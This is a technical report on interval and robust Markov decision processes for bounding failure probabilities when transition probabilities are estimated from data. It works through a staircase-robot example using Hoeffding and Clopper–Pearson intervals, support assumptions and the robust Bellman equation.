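# Interval and robust Markov decision processes for safety analysis with estimated transition probabilities

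## Why failure probabilities need bounds when the model is estimated

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system whose next state depends partly on a chosen action and partly on chance. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over next states. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. MDPs are common in robotics, operations research, artificial intelligence and formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of systems.

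Safety analysis estimates the probability that a system ever enters a failure state, meaning a state it must avoid, or that it does so within a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. This probability depends on the policy, the rule that chooses the actions. A policy can depend on the whole history and choose actions at random, but Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that such policies can be hard to store and explain, and that a policy that assigns one action to each state is the easiest to implement. Once the policy is fixed, the process becomes a Markov chain, in which the probability of reaching a failure state has a definite value.

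A computed failure probability is only as accurate as the transition probabilities behind it. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) write in their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that these probabilities often cannot be known exactly in practice. Analysts must estimate them from data, and the estimates have statistical error. Interval and robust MDPs account for this error by replacing each estimated probability with a set of values that the data allow. The analyst then computes the highest failure probability across these sets.

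### A robot beside a staircase

Suppose a robot works in a corridor next to a staircase. There it can drive fast or slow, and at either speed it finishes its job or drifts to the edge of the top step. At the edge, its only action is to recover, which returns it to the corridor or sends it down the stairs. Engineers have tried each action 200 times.

| State | Action | Outcomes in 200 tries | Observed frequencies |
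|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | fast | 160 done, 40 edge | 0.80, 0.20 |
| corridor | slow | 190 done, 10 edge | 0.95, 0.05 |
| edge | recover | 190 corridor, 10 fall | 0.95, 0.05 |

Write c for the probability of ever falling when the robot starts in the corridor, and e for the same probability from the edge. A fall counts as 1 and a finished job as 0. If the robot always drives fast, the observed frequencies give two equations:

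c = 0.20 × e

e = 0.05 + 0.95 × c

Substituting the second equation into the first gives c = 0.01 + 0.19 × c, so c = 0.01/0.81, or about 1.2%, and e is about 6.2%. The 0.01 is the chance of drifting to the edge and falling immediately, and the 0.19 is the chance of drifting to the edge and getting back, after which the process starts over. With a horizon of two steps, c would be 1.00%, and with four steps 1.19%, so later loops add very little.

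(In some systems a policy can circle forever without failing or finishing. The equations then have several solutions, and the smallest non-negative one is the failure probability. Here every loop eventually ends, so there is only one.)

If the robot always drives slowly, 0.05 replaces 0.20 in the first equation. Then c = 0.0025/0.9525, about 0.26%, and e is about 5.2%. Slow driving cuts the risk for a robot starting in the corridor to about a fifth of its previous value. It hardly helps a robot already at the edge, where only one action is available.

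### Why 0.26% is not a safety claim

Each frequency is estimated from 200 tries, so each has its own error. For a frequency of 5%, the standard error (the typical size of the error) is about 1.5 percentage points. Suppose the recover action really ends in a fall 8% of the time. About 7% of experiments with 200 tries would still show ten falls or fewer, so the engineers' ten falls do not rule out a rate of 8%. With 8% in the equations, fast driving fails 2.0% of the time, not 1.2%. If slow driving also leads to the edge 8% of the time, its failure probability is 0.69%, more than two and a half times the estimate. The two errors multiply because the robot falls only if it drifts to the edge and then fails to recover.

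Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) make this point more generally in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*. A policy's long-run value is a nonlinear function of the transition probabilities, so unbiased errors in the probabilities can bias the estimated value as well as scatter it. In *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004) had measured the scatter by sampling random ten-state Markov chains with rewards and computing the long-run value from the samples. For one chain with a true value of 1.78, a thousand estimates, each based on 200 samples per state, ranged roughly from 1 to 2.8. Even with about 1.5 million transactions over 64 states from a mail-order firm's records, the standard deviation was about 5% of the value. They also found that the bias was typically much smaller than the scatter, so correcting for it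 would leave most of the error.

All of that holds for a policy fixed in advance. Choosing the policy from the same data adds another error, which tends to make the policy look safer than it is. Suppose the robot had ten speed settings, all of which actually lead to the edge 5% of the time, and the engineers try each one 200 times. The counts vary by chance around ten, and the lowest of them averages about 5.6, a frequency of 2.8%. An optimiser that minimises estimated risk picks the setting with the lowest count. Each setting's estimate is unbiased, but selecting the lowest introduces a bias. Even with the correct 5% for recover, the estimated failure probability is then about 0.14%, while the true value is 0.26%.

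Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it for data-driven decisions in general, showing that a decision chosen to minimise average cost over a sample has, in expectation, a sample cost no higher than its true cost. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with an MDP. One action ends the episode with reward 0, while another leads to a state with many further actions, each with a noisy reward that averages −0.1. A learner that goes by the highest reward it has seen may well choose the second action, because some of the many noisy rewards will be positive.

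In the actual staircase data, with two speeds and counts of 40 and 10, the ranking is unlikely to be due to luck, so slow is very probably the safer speed. But the safety claim depends on how safe the slow speed is, which the ranking doesn't establish.

### Chance and ignorance

Even someone who knew every probability exactly could not predict whether the robot will fall on its next run, because the outcome depends on chance. Uncertainty about whether recover fails 5% or 8% of the time comes from ignorance, which more data can reduce. Mannor and colleagues call the resulting kinds of variation internal and parametric variance, and only internal variance averages out over many runs. The estimated model predicts about 123 falls in 10,000 fast runs, give or take about 11 by chance. If recover really fails 8% of the time, the expected number is about 196. A larger fleet would not close that gap,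 because every robot in it relies on the same wrong estimate.

*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) follows decision theorists in using "uncertainty" for randomness with known probabilities and "ambiguity" for cases where the probabilities themselves are unknown. Most later papers use "uncertainty set" for what Iyengar would call ambiguity, and this report does the same.

### From one model to a set of models

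An interval MDP gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound instead of a single value. The bounds must allow at least one valid probability distribution, so for every state and action the lower bounds sum to at most one and the upper bounds to at least one. An interval MDP therefore represents a set of ordinary MDPs with the same states and actions. Suppose the data are consistent with anything from a 2% to a 10% chance that slow driving leads to the edge, and with the same range for the chance that recover ends in a fall. The policy "always slow" has a failure probability between 0.04% and 1.1%. Deriving defensible intervals from the counts is a separate statistical problem.

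A robust MDP is the general case, in which the set of possible transition probabilities, called the uncertainty set, may have any shape. It may be a finite list of candidate models or a region around the estimate. It may also tie probabilities together. For example, if one slippery patch of floor affects both speeds, the set can require the two drift probabilities to rise together. Researchers call a set rectangular when it has no such ties between different states and actions, and rectangular sets are much easier to compute with.

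The usual way to describe the analysis is as a game. One player chooses the policy and wants the failure probability low. The other, called nature, chooses transition probabilities from the uncertainty set and wants it high. In Iyengar's account the adversary sees the policy before choosing. Written out, the worst-case failure probability from a state s is

V(s) = min over policies π of max over models P in U of F(π, P, s)

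where U is the uncertainty set and F(π, P, s) is the probability of reaching a failure state from s when the policy is π and the transition probabilities are P. Nobody supposes that the staircase is hostile. Nature is a way of talking about the maximum.

The rules must also specify whether nature chooses the transition probabilities once or can choose again at every step. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, treat both games for expected cost. A robot whose probabilities stay constant matches the game in which nature chooses once, but that game seems to be hard to solve over a finite horizon, so they solve the game in which nature can choose at every step. Nature can still make the same choice each time, so the extra freedom cannot lower the maximum, and the result is still an upper bound for the robot with constant probabilities.

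### Why the worst case bounds the truth

Let P* stand for the true transition probabilities, which nobody knows. If P* lies in U, then for every policy π and every starting state s

F(π, P*, s) ≤ max over P in U of F(π, P, s)

because the true model is one of the models over which the maximum runs. That is the entire proof. Iyengar states the counterpart for rewards, with the value under any model in the set lying between the robust value and an optimistic value that takes the best case instead of the worst.

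The inequality holds for all policies at once, including one chosen after looking at the data, so the optimizer's curse does not invalidate it. Whichever policy the minimisation returns, its true failure probability is at most its worst-case failure probability, which is V(s) for the policy that attains the minimum.

The bound on the failure probability is valid if the region of parameters used to compute it contains the true ones, and statistical methods can make this likely. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Wiesemann and colleagues use an observed history of the system to construct a region that contains the unknown parameters with a probability fixed in advance. They then look for the policy with the best worst case over that region. If the region contains the true parameters with probability at least 1−δ, the bound is valid with at least the same probability. Here δ limits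 the chance of drawing data that produces a region without the true parameters, not the chance that a run of the system fails. With δ at 5% and a bound of 1.1%, the true failure probability is at most 1.1% unless the data came from the at most 5% of experiments in which the region misses the true parameters.

A high worst-case failure probability does not show that the robot is dangerous, because the model that produces it may be far from the real one. If a cleaner waxes the floor after the engineers have finished counting transitions, P* may no longer lie in U, and the inequality is then no longer guaranteed to hold.

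### How the method developed

In operations research, Satia and Lave (1973) studied MDPs whose transition probabilities lie somewhere in a given polytope. Iyengar objects that this line of work gives no method for constructing the polytope. Givan, Leach and Dean introduced what is now usually called the interval MDP in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (1997), and the journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), made it widely known. Their method assigns each state an interval of values instead of one value, and for a given policy it finds the tightest interval that is correct for every MDP in the set. They intended the model for unknown parameters and also for lumping similar states together, with the intervals covering the differences between those states.

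Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, independently made the link to statistics a few years later. Both build their uncertainty sets from confidence regions and solve the game with a robust form of the Bellman equation, the step-by-step recursion that also solves ordinary MDPs. The robust form takes only modestly more computation. Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with getting the computational results first, but says that they did not prove that their recursion yields the value of the game. In their earlier conference paper, Nilim and El Ghaoui warned that interval matrices can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies.

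Most of these infinite-horizon results rely on discounting, which multiplies outcomes at each later step by another factor below one. This makes sense for money, but in safety analysis it understates the risk, since a fall at step 50 is as bad as a fall at step 2. A discount factor of 0.9 would lower the always-fast robot's computed failure probability from 1.2% to 0.96%.

Wu and Koutsoukos (2008), in *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, removed the discount, which takes some care because each iteration then need not shrink the error by a fixed factor. Their construction gives a reward of 1 on arrival at a target state and then sends the system to a terminal state that gives none, so the expected total reward equals the probability of ever reaching the target. They show that the iteration converges when it starts from zero, in a number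 of steps polynomial in the size of the model. Their detailed proofs cover a policy that maximises the chance of reaching good states under the most favourable transition probabilities in the set. In the problem that matters for safety, the policy minimises the probability of reaching unsafe states and nature maximises it. They remark only that this case works in a similar fashion.

### What the analysis needs as input

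The analyst needs a list of states and actions detailed enough for the Markov assumption to hold. If the robot slips more often when its battery is low, the state must include the battery level, and even carefully constructed intervals can't correct for leaving it out. The analyst must also label the failure states. Here only "fall" is labeled, but a cautious engineer might add "edge". If the question concerns a limited period, the analyst also needs a horizon. Finally, the analyst needs counts of next states for each state and action, and a description of how the engineers collected them, because a confidence statement assumes a particular way of sampling.

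The user has to choose the remaining two inputs, preferably before seeing the results. The risk limit r is the highest failure probability the user accepts, and δ is the highest probability the user accepts that the uncertainty set does not contain the true transition probabilities. It is easy to set r and δ separately and forget to compare them. If the user deploys the robot only when the computed bound is at most r, the overall probability that the robot is deployed and a given run fails is at most r + δ. With r at 1% and δ at 5%, most of that total comes from δ.

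## Turning transition counts into probability intervals

The confidence level 1−δ applies to all the intervals of an interval MDP together, because the true model lies outside the uncertainty set if even one interval misses its true probability. The usual procedure is to count transitions, choose δ, divide it among the unknown probabilities and compute an interval for each.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, split logged runs of a system into triples of state, action and next state. Relying on the Markov property, they treat each triple as an independent trial. For each state and action, they count the number of tries, n, and for each next state, the number of times, k, that the action led there. n usually differs from action to action, and each interval uses its own n. If nobody has tried an action, *Robust Parameter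 Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) uses the interval from 0 to 1. In the worst case that action then fails every time, so a policy optimised for the worst case will avoid it where possible.

In the staircase example, n is 200 throughout. Each action has two outcomes whose probabilities sum to one, so an interval for one outcome also fixes the interval for the other. That leaves three probabilities to estimate: fast to edge, slow to edge, and recover to fall. This shortcut works less well with more outcomes. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) point out in *What Are the Odds?* that knowing two of three probabilities to within c gives the third only to within 2c, so it is better to estimate all three directly.

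### Dividing the error among the intervals

If there are T unknown probabilities and each interval has a chance of at most δ_T = δ/T of missing its true value, the chance that at least one interval misses is at most T × δ_T = δ. This is the union bound. It holds whether or not the errors are independent, because the probability of "A or B" never exceeds the probability of A plus the probability of B. With δ = 0.05 and T = 3, δ_T is about 0.0167.

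The shares don't have to be equal. The engineers could give recover a larger share than the two speeds, as long as the shares add up to δ and the engineers fix them before looking at the counts.

### Three formulas

The simplest interval comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It runs from k/n − h to k/n + h, cut off at 0 and 1, with the half-width

h = √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2n) )

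For the robot, ln(2/0.0167) is 4.79 and h = √(4.79/400) = 0.109. The upper bounds are therefore 0.309 for fast to edge and 0.159 for both slow to edge and recover to fall. The formula uses only n and δ_T, so every action gets the same half-width, which is wider than necessary for rare events. Hoeffding's inequality covers any independent quantities between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for the largest possible variance, 0.25, whereas an event that happens 5% of the time has a variance of 0.0475.

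Clopper and Pearson (1934) work with the binomial distribution itself. Their upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer occurrences in n trials would have a probability of exactly δ_T/2, and their lower bound is the value at which k or more occurrences would have that probability. If recover really ended in a fall 10.0% of the time, ten or fewer falls in 200 tries would happen in only 0.83% of experiments, so 0.100 is the upper bound. Software usually computes the two ends from the beta distribution:

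lower = B(δ_T/2; k, n − k + 1)

upper = B(1 − δ_T/2; k + 1, n − k)

Here B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b. If k is 0 the lower bound is 0, and if k equals n the upper bound is 1.

Edwin Wilson's interval of 1927 uses the normal approximation to the binomial. It contains every p for which

|k/n − p| ≤ z √( p(1 − p)/n )

where z is the 1 − δ_T/2 quantile of the standard normal distribution, here 2.39. A later version, with what statisticians call a continuity correction, subtracts 1/(2n) from the left-hand side before comparing. This widens the interval a little, to allow for the fact that counts are whole numbers.

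| Method | Fast to edge (40 of 200) | Slow to edge, recover to fall (10 of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.091 to 0.309 | 0 to 0.159 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.137 to 0.276 | 0.020 to 0.100 |
| Wilson, corrected | 0.139 to 0.278 | 0.022 to 0.104 |

The range of 2% to 10% assumed earlier for the slow robot is the Clopper–Pearson interval, and it led to the bound of 1.1%. Hoeffding's interval, with the same data and the same δ, leads to a bound of 2.9%. The engineers would need to try the recover action about 960 times, instead of 200, to bring Hoeffding's upper bound for it down to 0.100.

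In this small example, analysts know before seeing any data that more drifting and more falling can only raise the risk. They therefore don't need the lower bounds and could assign all of δ_T to the upper bound, for which Clopper–Pearson then gives 0.094. In larger models, analysts often don't know in advance whether a higher or lower probability for a given transition raises the risk, so they keep both bounds.

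### What a larger model costs

The union bound widens the intervals only slowly as the number of transitions grows, because δ_T enters Hoeffding's formula through a logarithm. With 10,000 intervals, δ_T falls to 0.000005 and the half-width at 200 tries rises from 0.109 to 0.180. For ten falls in 200 tries, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound rises from 0.100 to 0.156. About 540 tries per action would bring the Hoeffding half-width back to 0.109. The main difficulty with a large model is having to try every action hundreds of times.

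If the engineers sample each action separately, the errors for different actions are independent, so Meggendorfer and colleagues replace the union bound with a product. Each of the robot's three intervals can then miss the true probability with probability 1 − 0.95^(1/3), or 1.70%, instead of 1.67%. Hoeffding's half-width shrinks only slightly, from 0.1094 to 0.1092.

The error rate δ should be divided by the number of transitions T before the Hoeffding half-width is computed. The printed formula in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) computes the half-width at the full error rate and then divides it by T. The intervals would get narrower as the model grew, when they should get wider. The robot's model has six transitions, so the half-width would be 0.096/6 = 0.016. The standard error of the fast robot's drift frequency is 0.028, so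 the interval for that one probability would miss the true value in more than half of all experiments. Anyone who reimplements the method should use δ/T inside the logarithm.

### Which intervals carry a guarantee

An interval has a finite-sample guarantee if, for every true p and every n, it contains p with at least the stated probability. The Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson intervals both have this guarantee. The Clopper–Pearson interval is often called "exact", although for many values of p it contains p with more than the stated probability.

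The Wald interval, k/n ± z√( (k/n)(1 − k/n)/n ), which appears in most introductory textbooks, has no such guarantee. If no fall occurs, it shrinks to the single point 0, which would mean that a fall is impossible. If the true rate of some fall is 0.1%, this happens in 82% of experiments with 200 tries. Wilson's original interval does much better, but it reaches the stated probability only on average over all values of p, which is not much help to an analyst who has one system with one unknown p.

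Sources disagree about the corrected Wilson interval. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer and colleagues state as a theorem that it has the guarantee, and Schnitzer and colleagues build their intervals on that result. But Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), a team that includes Meggendorfer and both coauthors, list it among the unsound methods in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*. They report that it falls short of the guarantee at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1.

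A calculation with the robot's numbers supports the more recent verdict. A transition with a true probability of 0.00018 has a 3.5% chance of occurring at least once in 200 tries. Even one occurrence puts the lower end of the corrected Wilson interval at 0.000187 or higher, just above the true probability, so the interval misses in 3.5% of experiments, about twice the permitted 1.67%. The discrepancy is much larger with 10,000 intervals. Each may then miss with probability 0.0005%, but an interval for a true probability just under 0.00006 misses with probability about 1.1%.

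This error is harmless for a rare fall, because the lower bound is too high and the worst case uses the upper bound. It could matter for a rare transition to safety. There is little reason to accept the error, since Clopper–Pearson gives an interval of nearly the same width, and its upper bound is also lower for the robot's ten falls.

Other methods also have drawbacks. Bennett's inequality uses the variance, which the analyst doesn't know, and inserting the largest possible value in practice always gives a worse result than Hoeffding's. Some newer inequalities estimate the variance from the data, but Meggendorfer and colleagues find that they help only when the sample is large and p is not near one half. In the staircase example, the best-known of these, by Maurer and Pontil (2009), gives an upper bound of 0.165 for recover, slightly above Hoeffding's 0.159. Bayesian intervals need a prior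 distribution over p, which is fine if there is a good reason for one. Budde and colleagues also mention methods by Blyth, Still and Casella, and by Wang, that produce the shortest intervals in a certain sense, but these take a lot of computation and are hard to program.

All these guarantees assume that the engineers chose 200 tries in advance. If they had stopped as soon as the interval looked narrow enough, even Clopper–Pearson would lose its guarantee, because the width depends on the same random counts as the estimate. Some intervals remain valid under repeated updating, which matters when a system keeps learning after deployment.

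### How far better statistics reduce the data needed

Meggendorfer and colleagues measured how much these choices matter in statistical model checking, which estimates a system's properties from sampled runs. Their baseline was the field's standard method, which divides δ equally over all transitions and computes a Hoeffding interval for each. They calculated how many samples each method needs in the worst case to learn every probability to a given precision, using models from the benchmark suite of PRISM, a widely used verification tool, and one additional model of a Mars rover.

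| Change to the baseline | Reduction in samples: smallest | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected Wilson interval | 1.20 times | 1.29 | 1.44 |
| Clopper–Pearson interval | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| One interval for two-outcome actions | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Independence instead of the union bound | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Merging chains of states | 1.00 | 1.23 | 2.01 |
| All improvements that use only the model | 1.22 | 1.75 | 3.09 |
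| Also leaving out irrelevant transitions | 1.60 | 90.59 | 1,578.88 |

Better intervals improve only modestly on Hoeffding's inequality in the worst case, a probability of one half, because Hoeffding's inequality is least loose there. The gain is larger for rare events, such as most failures. In the robot example, 200 tries are enough instead of 960. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson rows are almost identical, so choosing Clopper–Pearson for its guaranteed coverage has almost no disadvantage.

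Merging chains applies to a state that only one action leads to. The analyst estimates the product of the probability of entering the state and the probability of what happens next as a single number, instead of estimating each probability separately. The robot's edge doesn't qualify because both speeds lead to it.

The largest savings come from transitions whose exact probabilities cannot affect the answer. If an action is certain to lead directly to the goal, the transition probabilities of the other actions in that state don't matter. Similarly, in safety analysis, if a policy can stay forever in a group of states that contains no failure state, it can achieve a failure probability of zero from there, whatever the exact probabilities inside the group. This argument depends on which transitions are possible, but not on how likely they are.

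The average of 90.59 in the table overstates the typical saving, because one instance, the probability of a crash in a Pacman game, has a factor of 1,579. The median over the 26 instances is about 5.

In another experiment, the team ran the baseline on a fixed set of simulated runs, then looked for the smallest subset of those runs that gave the improved method an equally narrow interval for the final probability. For the Pacman crash, the improved method needed 99 runs where the baseline used 1,560. For one version of a network protocol called Zeroconf, it needed 455 where the baseline used 61,140. It needed less than a tenth of the runs in six of the nine models, but about half in two others. Some of the intervals are too wide to be of much use, however. In one wireless network model, both methods produce an interval 0.91 wide, and the improved one still needs 179,046 runs.

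*What Are the Odds?* also shows that an interval Badings and colleagues (2023) introduced for control systems with irregular noise is a Clopper–Pearson interval with an error rate n times smaller than necessary. They derived it from scenario optimisation, a theory of decisions based on random samples, and its formula looks quite different from the classical ones. Meggendorfer and colleagues wrote both intervals as binomial sums and found that the equations differ in only one term. Clopper and Pearson put a probability of δ_T/2 in each tail, while the scenario-based interval puts δ_T/(2n) there. The scenario-based interval is therefore valid, but it always contains the ordinary one. For the robot's ten falls in 200 tries, it gives an upper bound of 0.139 instead of 0.100. Switching to the ordinary formula makes the interval narrower without any new data.

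Papers from 2026 still use the basic method. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) considers both Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson intervals and uses Clopper–Pearson in all experiments because it is typically tighter. *Robust Parameter Learning* also names Clopper–Pearson as a suitable choice. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses Hoeffding, but centres the interval on an estimate that combines the counts with a prior. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the distance between the true probability and the observed frequency, so it applies directly only when the estimate equals that frequency, as it does with a uniform prior. Any other prior shifts the centre of the interval, and the width should allow for that shift.

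Other methods bound the whole distribution of next states at once, for example with L1 balls, or pool the counts of transitions that share a parameter. Both can tighten loose bounds.

### Transitions that never appeared

None of the 200 slow runs ended with the robot falling directly from the corridor. It is tempting to leave that transition out of the model, but a count of zero doesn't prove that the probability is zero. With k = 0, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound solves

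(1 − p)^200 = δ_T/2

which gives p = 2.4%. Hoeffding's bound is again 10.9%. With 2,000 tries and no direct fall, Clopper–Pearson would still allow 0.24%.

The cautious solution is to give every conceivable transition an interval. The robot has four possible next states for each of three actions, so T rises from 3 to 12 and the bound for a zero count rises from 2.4% to 3.0%. The worst-case failure probability of "always slow" then rises from 1.1% to about 4.2%, and most of that comes from a kind of fall that nobody has observed.

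The problem is worse for systems that run for a long time. A robot that patrols the corridor forever, with a one-in-a-billion chance of falling on each round, will eventually fall with certainty, but no realistic amount of data can distinguish it from a robot that cannot fall. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) concludes that if the analyst knows neither which transitions are possible nor a lower bound on their probabilities, no finite sample can, in general, yield a guaranteed approximation of the probability of ever reaching a state. The intervals are still valid, but the resulting upper bound on that probability may stay at 1. The problem is milder over a short horizon, because an unseen transition of probability q can add at most about q per step to the probability of reaching the state.

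### Assuming a known support

The usual solution is to assume that the support is known, meaning that someone can list every next state with non-zero probability. Suilen and colleagues make this assumption explicitly. Their model omits impossible transitions and gives transitions that are certain the interval [1, 1], so only the rest need estimating. Many analysts know the support. A building's map shows which rooms adjoin, and a program's code shows which states can follow which. The assumption reduces the number of intervals, permits the savings for irrelevant transitions, and works even when each action has been tried only a few times.

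A transition that is in the list but not in the data keeps its interval. Schnitzer and colleagues also raise the interval's lower bound from zero to a tiny positive number, because the computation would be more complicated if nature could remove the transition. This number must be smaller than the transition's true probability, or the interval will exclude that probability.

Leaving a possible transition off the list is more serious. Suppose slow driving ends in a direct fall 1% of the time, with a 5% chance of drifting to the edge as before. The true failure probability is then 1.3%, above the 1.1% that the engineers computed. In 200 tries, there is a 13% chance that they see no direct fall. The confidence level doesn't cover this kind of error, and collecting more data on the listed transitions only makes the wrong bound look more precise. A single observed direct fall would show that the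 list is incomplete, so the analyst should check new data against the list and never discard an "impossible" observation as noise.

Listing too many transitions is usually safer than listing too few, provided the extra transitions keep lower bounds of zero, because it makes the result more conservative.

### Assuming a minimum probability

The alternative is to assume that every possible transition has at least some known probability, p_min. The support can then come from the data. A transition with probability p_min or more fails to appear in n independent tries with probability at most (1 − p_min)^n. To push this below a chosen error ε, the engineers need

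n ≥ ln(ε) / ln(1 − p_min)

For p_min = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, this is 6.908/0.01005 = 687.3, which rounds up to 688 tries. That figure covers one candidate transition. The robot's model has six unseen candidates, two for each action, and dividing the same ε among them raises the requirement to 866 tries per action. The analyst must also add ε to δ, because overlooking a transition can also make the uncertainty set exclude the true transition probabilities.

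*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for missing transitions that uses the intervals already computed. If the lower bounds of all the observed next states add up to more than 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, which is too small for another transition. Meggendorfer and colleagues print the threshold as p_min instead of 1 − p_min. This must be a slip, since a single next state with a lower bound above p_min would then be enough to pass.

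The test uses no extra error probability, but it can need far more data than the direct count, which depends only on whether any other outcome has occurred. For slow driving, with 200 tries and the error probability divided over 12 transitions, the two lower bounds add up to about 0.91, well short of 0.99. At the same frequencies, the robot would need around 16,000 tries to pass, because the gap between the sum and 1 is as wide as a whole confidence interval.

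Using p_min is appealing because one number replaces a complete list of transitions. That number may be easy to find in a simulator or a formal model, and Budde and colleagues assume that a lower limit can be read off the model's syntax. A real staircase has no such syntax, and no physical law keeps a robot's probability of an accident above 1%. Choosing a smaller p_min is more careful, but it proportionally increases the number of tries needed for the same error, to 6,905 for p_min = 0.001 and about 6.9 million for p_min = 0.000001.

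If the assumption is false, the method can delete the rare transitions that safety analysis is meant to catch. With p_min set to 0.01, a direct fall with a true probability of 0.001 goes unseen in 688 tries about half the time, and the analyst then removes it from the model. This understates the risk of a fall by around 0.1 percentage points for a robot that makes one trip, but a robot that makes thousands of trips is almost certain to fall, and the model may show none of that risk. Without the p_min assumption, the transition would have stayed in the model with a small upper bound despite the zero count.

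Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested both assumptions on learned models of a media-streaming system, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action and a confidence level of 95%. When their method inferred the support from p_min, it needed a minimum number of samples from every action to return a result. When the support was known, it could return a result with fewer samples, but in a slippery version of Pacman it still failed at small sample sizes because the intervals were too wide to meet the risk limit.

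An analyst can also combine the approaches by using the map to exclude physically impossible transitions and keeping every conceivable failure in the model, even if it was never observed. For the robot, this means including a direct fall as a possible outcome at both speeds, which gives seven intervals and a worst-case failure probability of about 3.9% for slow driving. If the engineers collected 2,000 slow runs with the same frequencies and still no direct fall, the bound would drop to about 1.0%, slightly below the figure they obtained by assuming such falls cannot happen.

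## Computing the worst-case probability of failure

Nature's worst choice is obvious in the staircase example, but in a larger model, whether a transition is dangerous depends on what can happen after it, which depends on later actions. The standard computation therefore finds the policy and nature's choices together.

### The robust Bellman equation

Let V(s) be the worst-case failure probability from state s. It is 1 in a failure state and 0 in a safe state that the system never leaves, such as "done". In every other state

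V(s) = min over actions a of max over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × V(s′)

Here U(s, a) is the uncertainty set for action a in state s, p is one of the distributions in that set, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The minimum is over the policy's actions, and the maximum is over the distributions nature can choose. The equation lets nature choose separately for each state and action, which is correct for rectangular sets. If probabilities for different states or actions depend on the same unknown, such as how slippery the floor is, V is still an upper bound on the worst-case probability of failure but may overestimate it.

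Value iteration solves the equation by repeated substitution. It starts with 1 for failure states and 0 for all others, puts these values into the right-hand side, and uses the results as the next set of values. After k rounds, V(s) is the worst-case probability of failing within k steps. A horizon of 200 steps therefore takes 200 rounds, and the best action may depend on how many steps are left. Without a horizon, the values rise towards the smallest solution of the equation, which is the worst-case probability of ever failing.

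The equation lets nature choose again at every step, whereas the real robot's probabilities stay the same. This makes no difference for interval MDPs without a horizon. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) prove in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* that nature has an optimal strategy that always makes the same choice for the same state and action. The policy also needs only one fixed action per state.

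### Nature's move inside the intervals

A simple rule solves the inner maximum for intervals, even though an interval usually contains infinitely many probabilities. The rule first assigns each next state its lower bound. It then distributes the remaining probability among the next states in descending order of value, filling each one up to its upper bound before moving on to the next.

Suppose an action has three possible next states, A, B and C, with failure probabilities of 1, 0.4 and 0.1.

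| Next state | Value | Interval | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.65, which leaves nature 0.35 to assign. Nature assigns 0.20 to A, which brings A to its upper bound, and the remaining 0.15 to B. The worst-case probability of failure is 0.25 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.43. Assigning the 0.35 in the opposite order gives the best case, 0.22.

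No other distribution gives a larger sum than this one. If a distribution gave A less than its upper bound and B or C more than its lower bound, moving a little of that probability to A would raise the sum. The same argument applies to B and C.

The rule takes little more time than sorting the next states by value. Nature can always find its best choice at a corner of the uncertainty set, meaning a distribution that isn't a mixture of two others in the set. Checking every corner would therefore also work, but there may be far too many of them. With 21 next states, each with an interval from 1/42 to 3/42, there are 3,879,876 corners. This example comes from *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026). The formula there has 22 in place of 42, which must be a slip, because the probabilities at the corners the paper describes would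 then add up to almost two.

### The robot's worst case

With the Clopper–Pearson intervals, fast driving leads to the edge at most 27.6% of the time, slow driving at most 10.0%, and recover ends in a fall at most 10.0% of the time. Falling has the highest value and finishing the lowest, so nature pushes all three probabilities to their upper bounds. With c and e for the corridor and the edge as before, the robust Bellman equation becomes

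c = min(0.276 × e, 0.100 × e)

e = 0.100 + 0.900 × c

Slow driving gives the minimum, so c = 0.010/0.910, about 1.1%, and e is about 11.0%. Replacing the minimum with 0.276 × e gives the worst case for a robot that always drives fast.

| Intervals | Always fast, from corridor | Always slow, from corridor | Always slow, from edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 6.7% | 2.9% | 18.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 3.7% | 1.1% | 11.0% |

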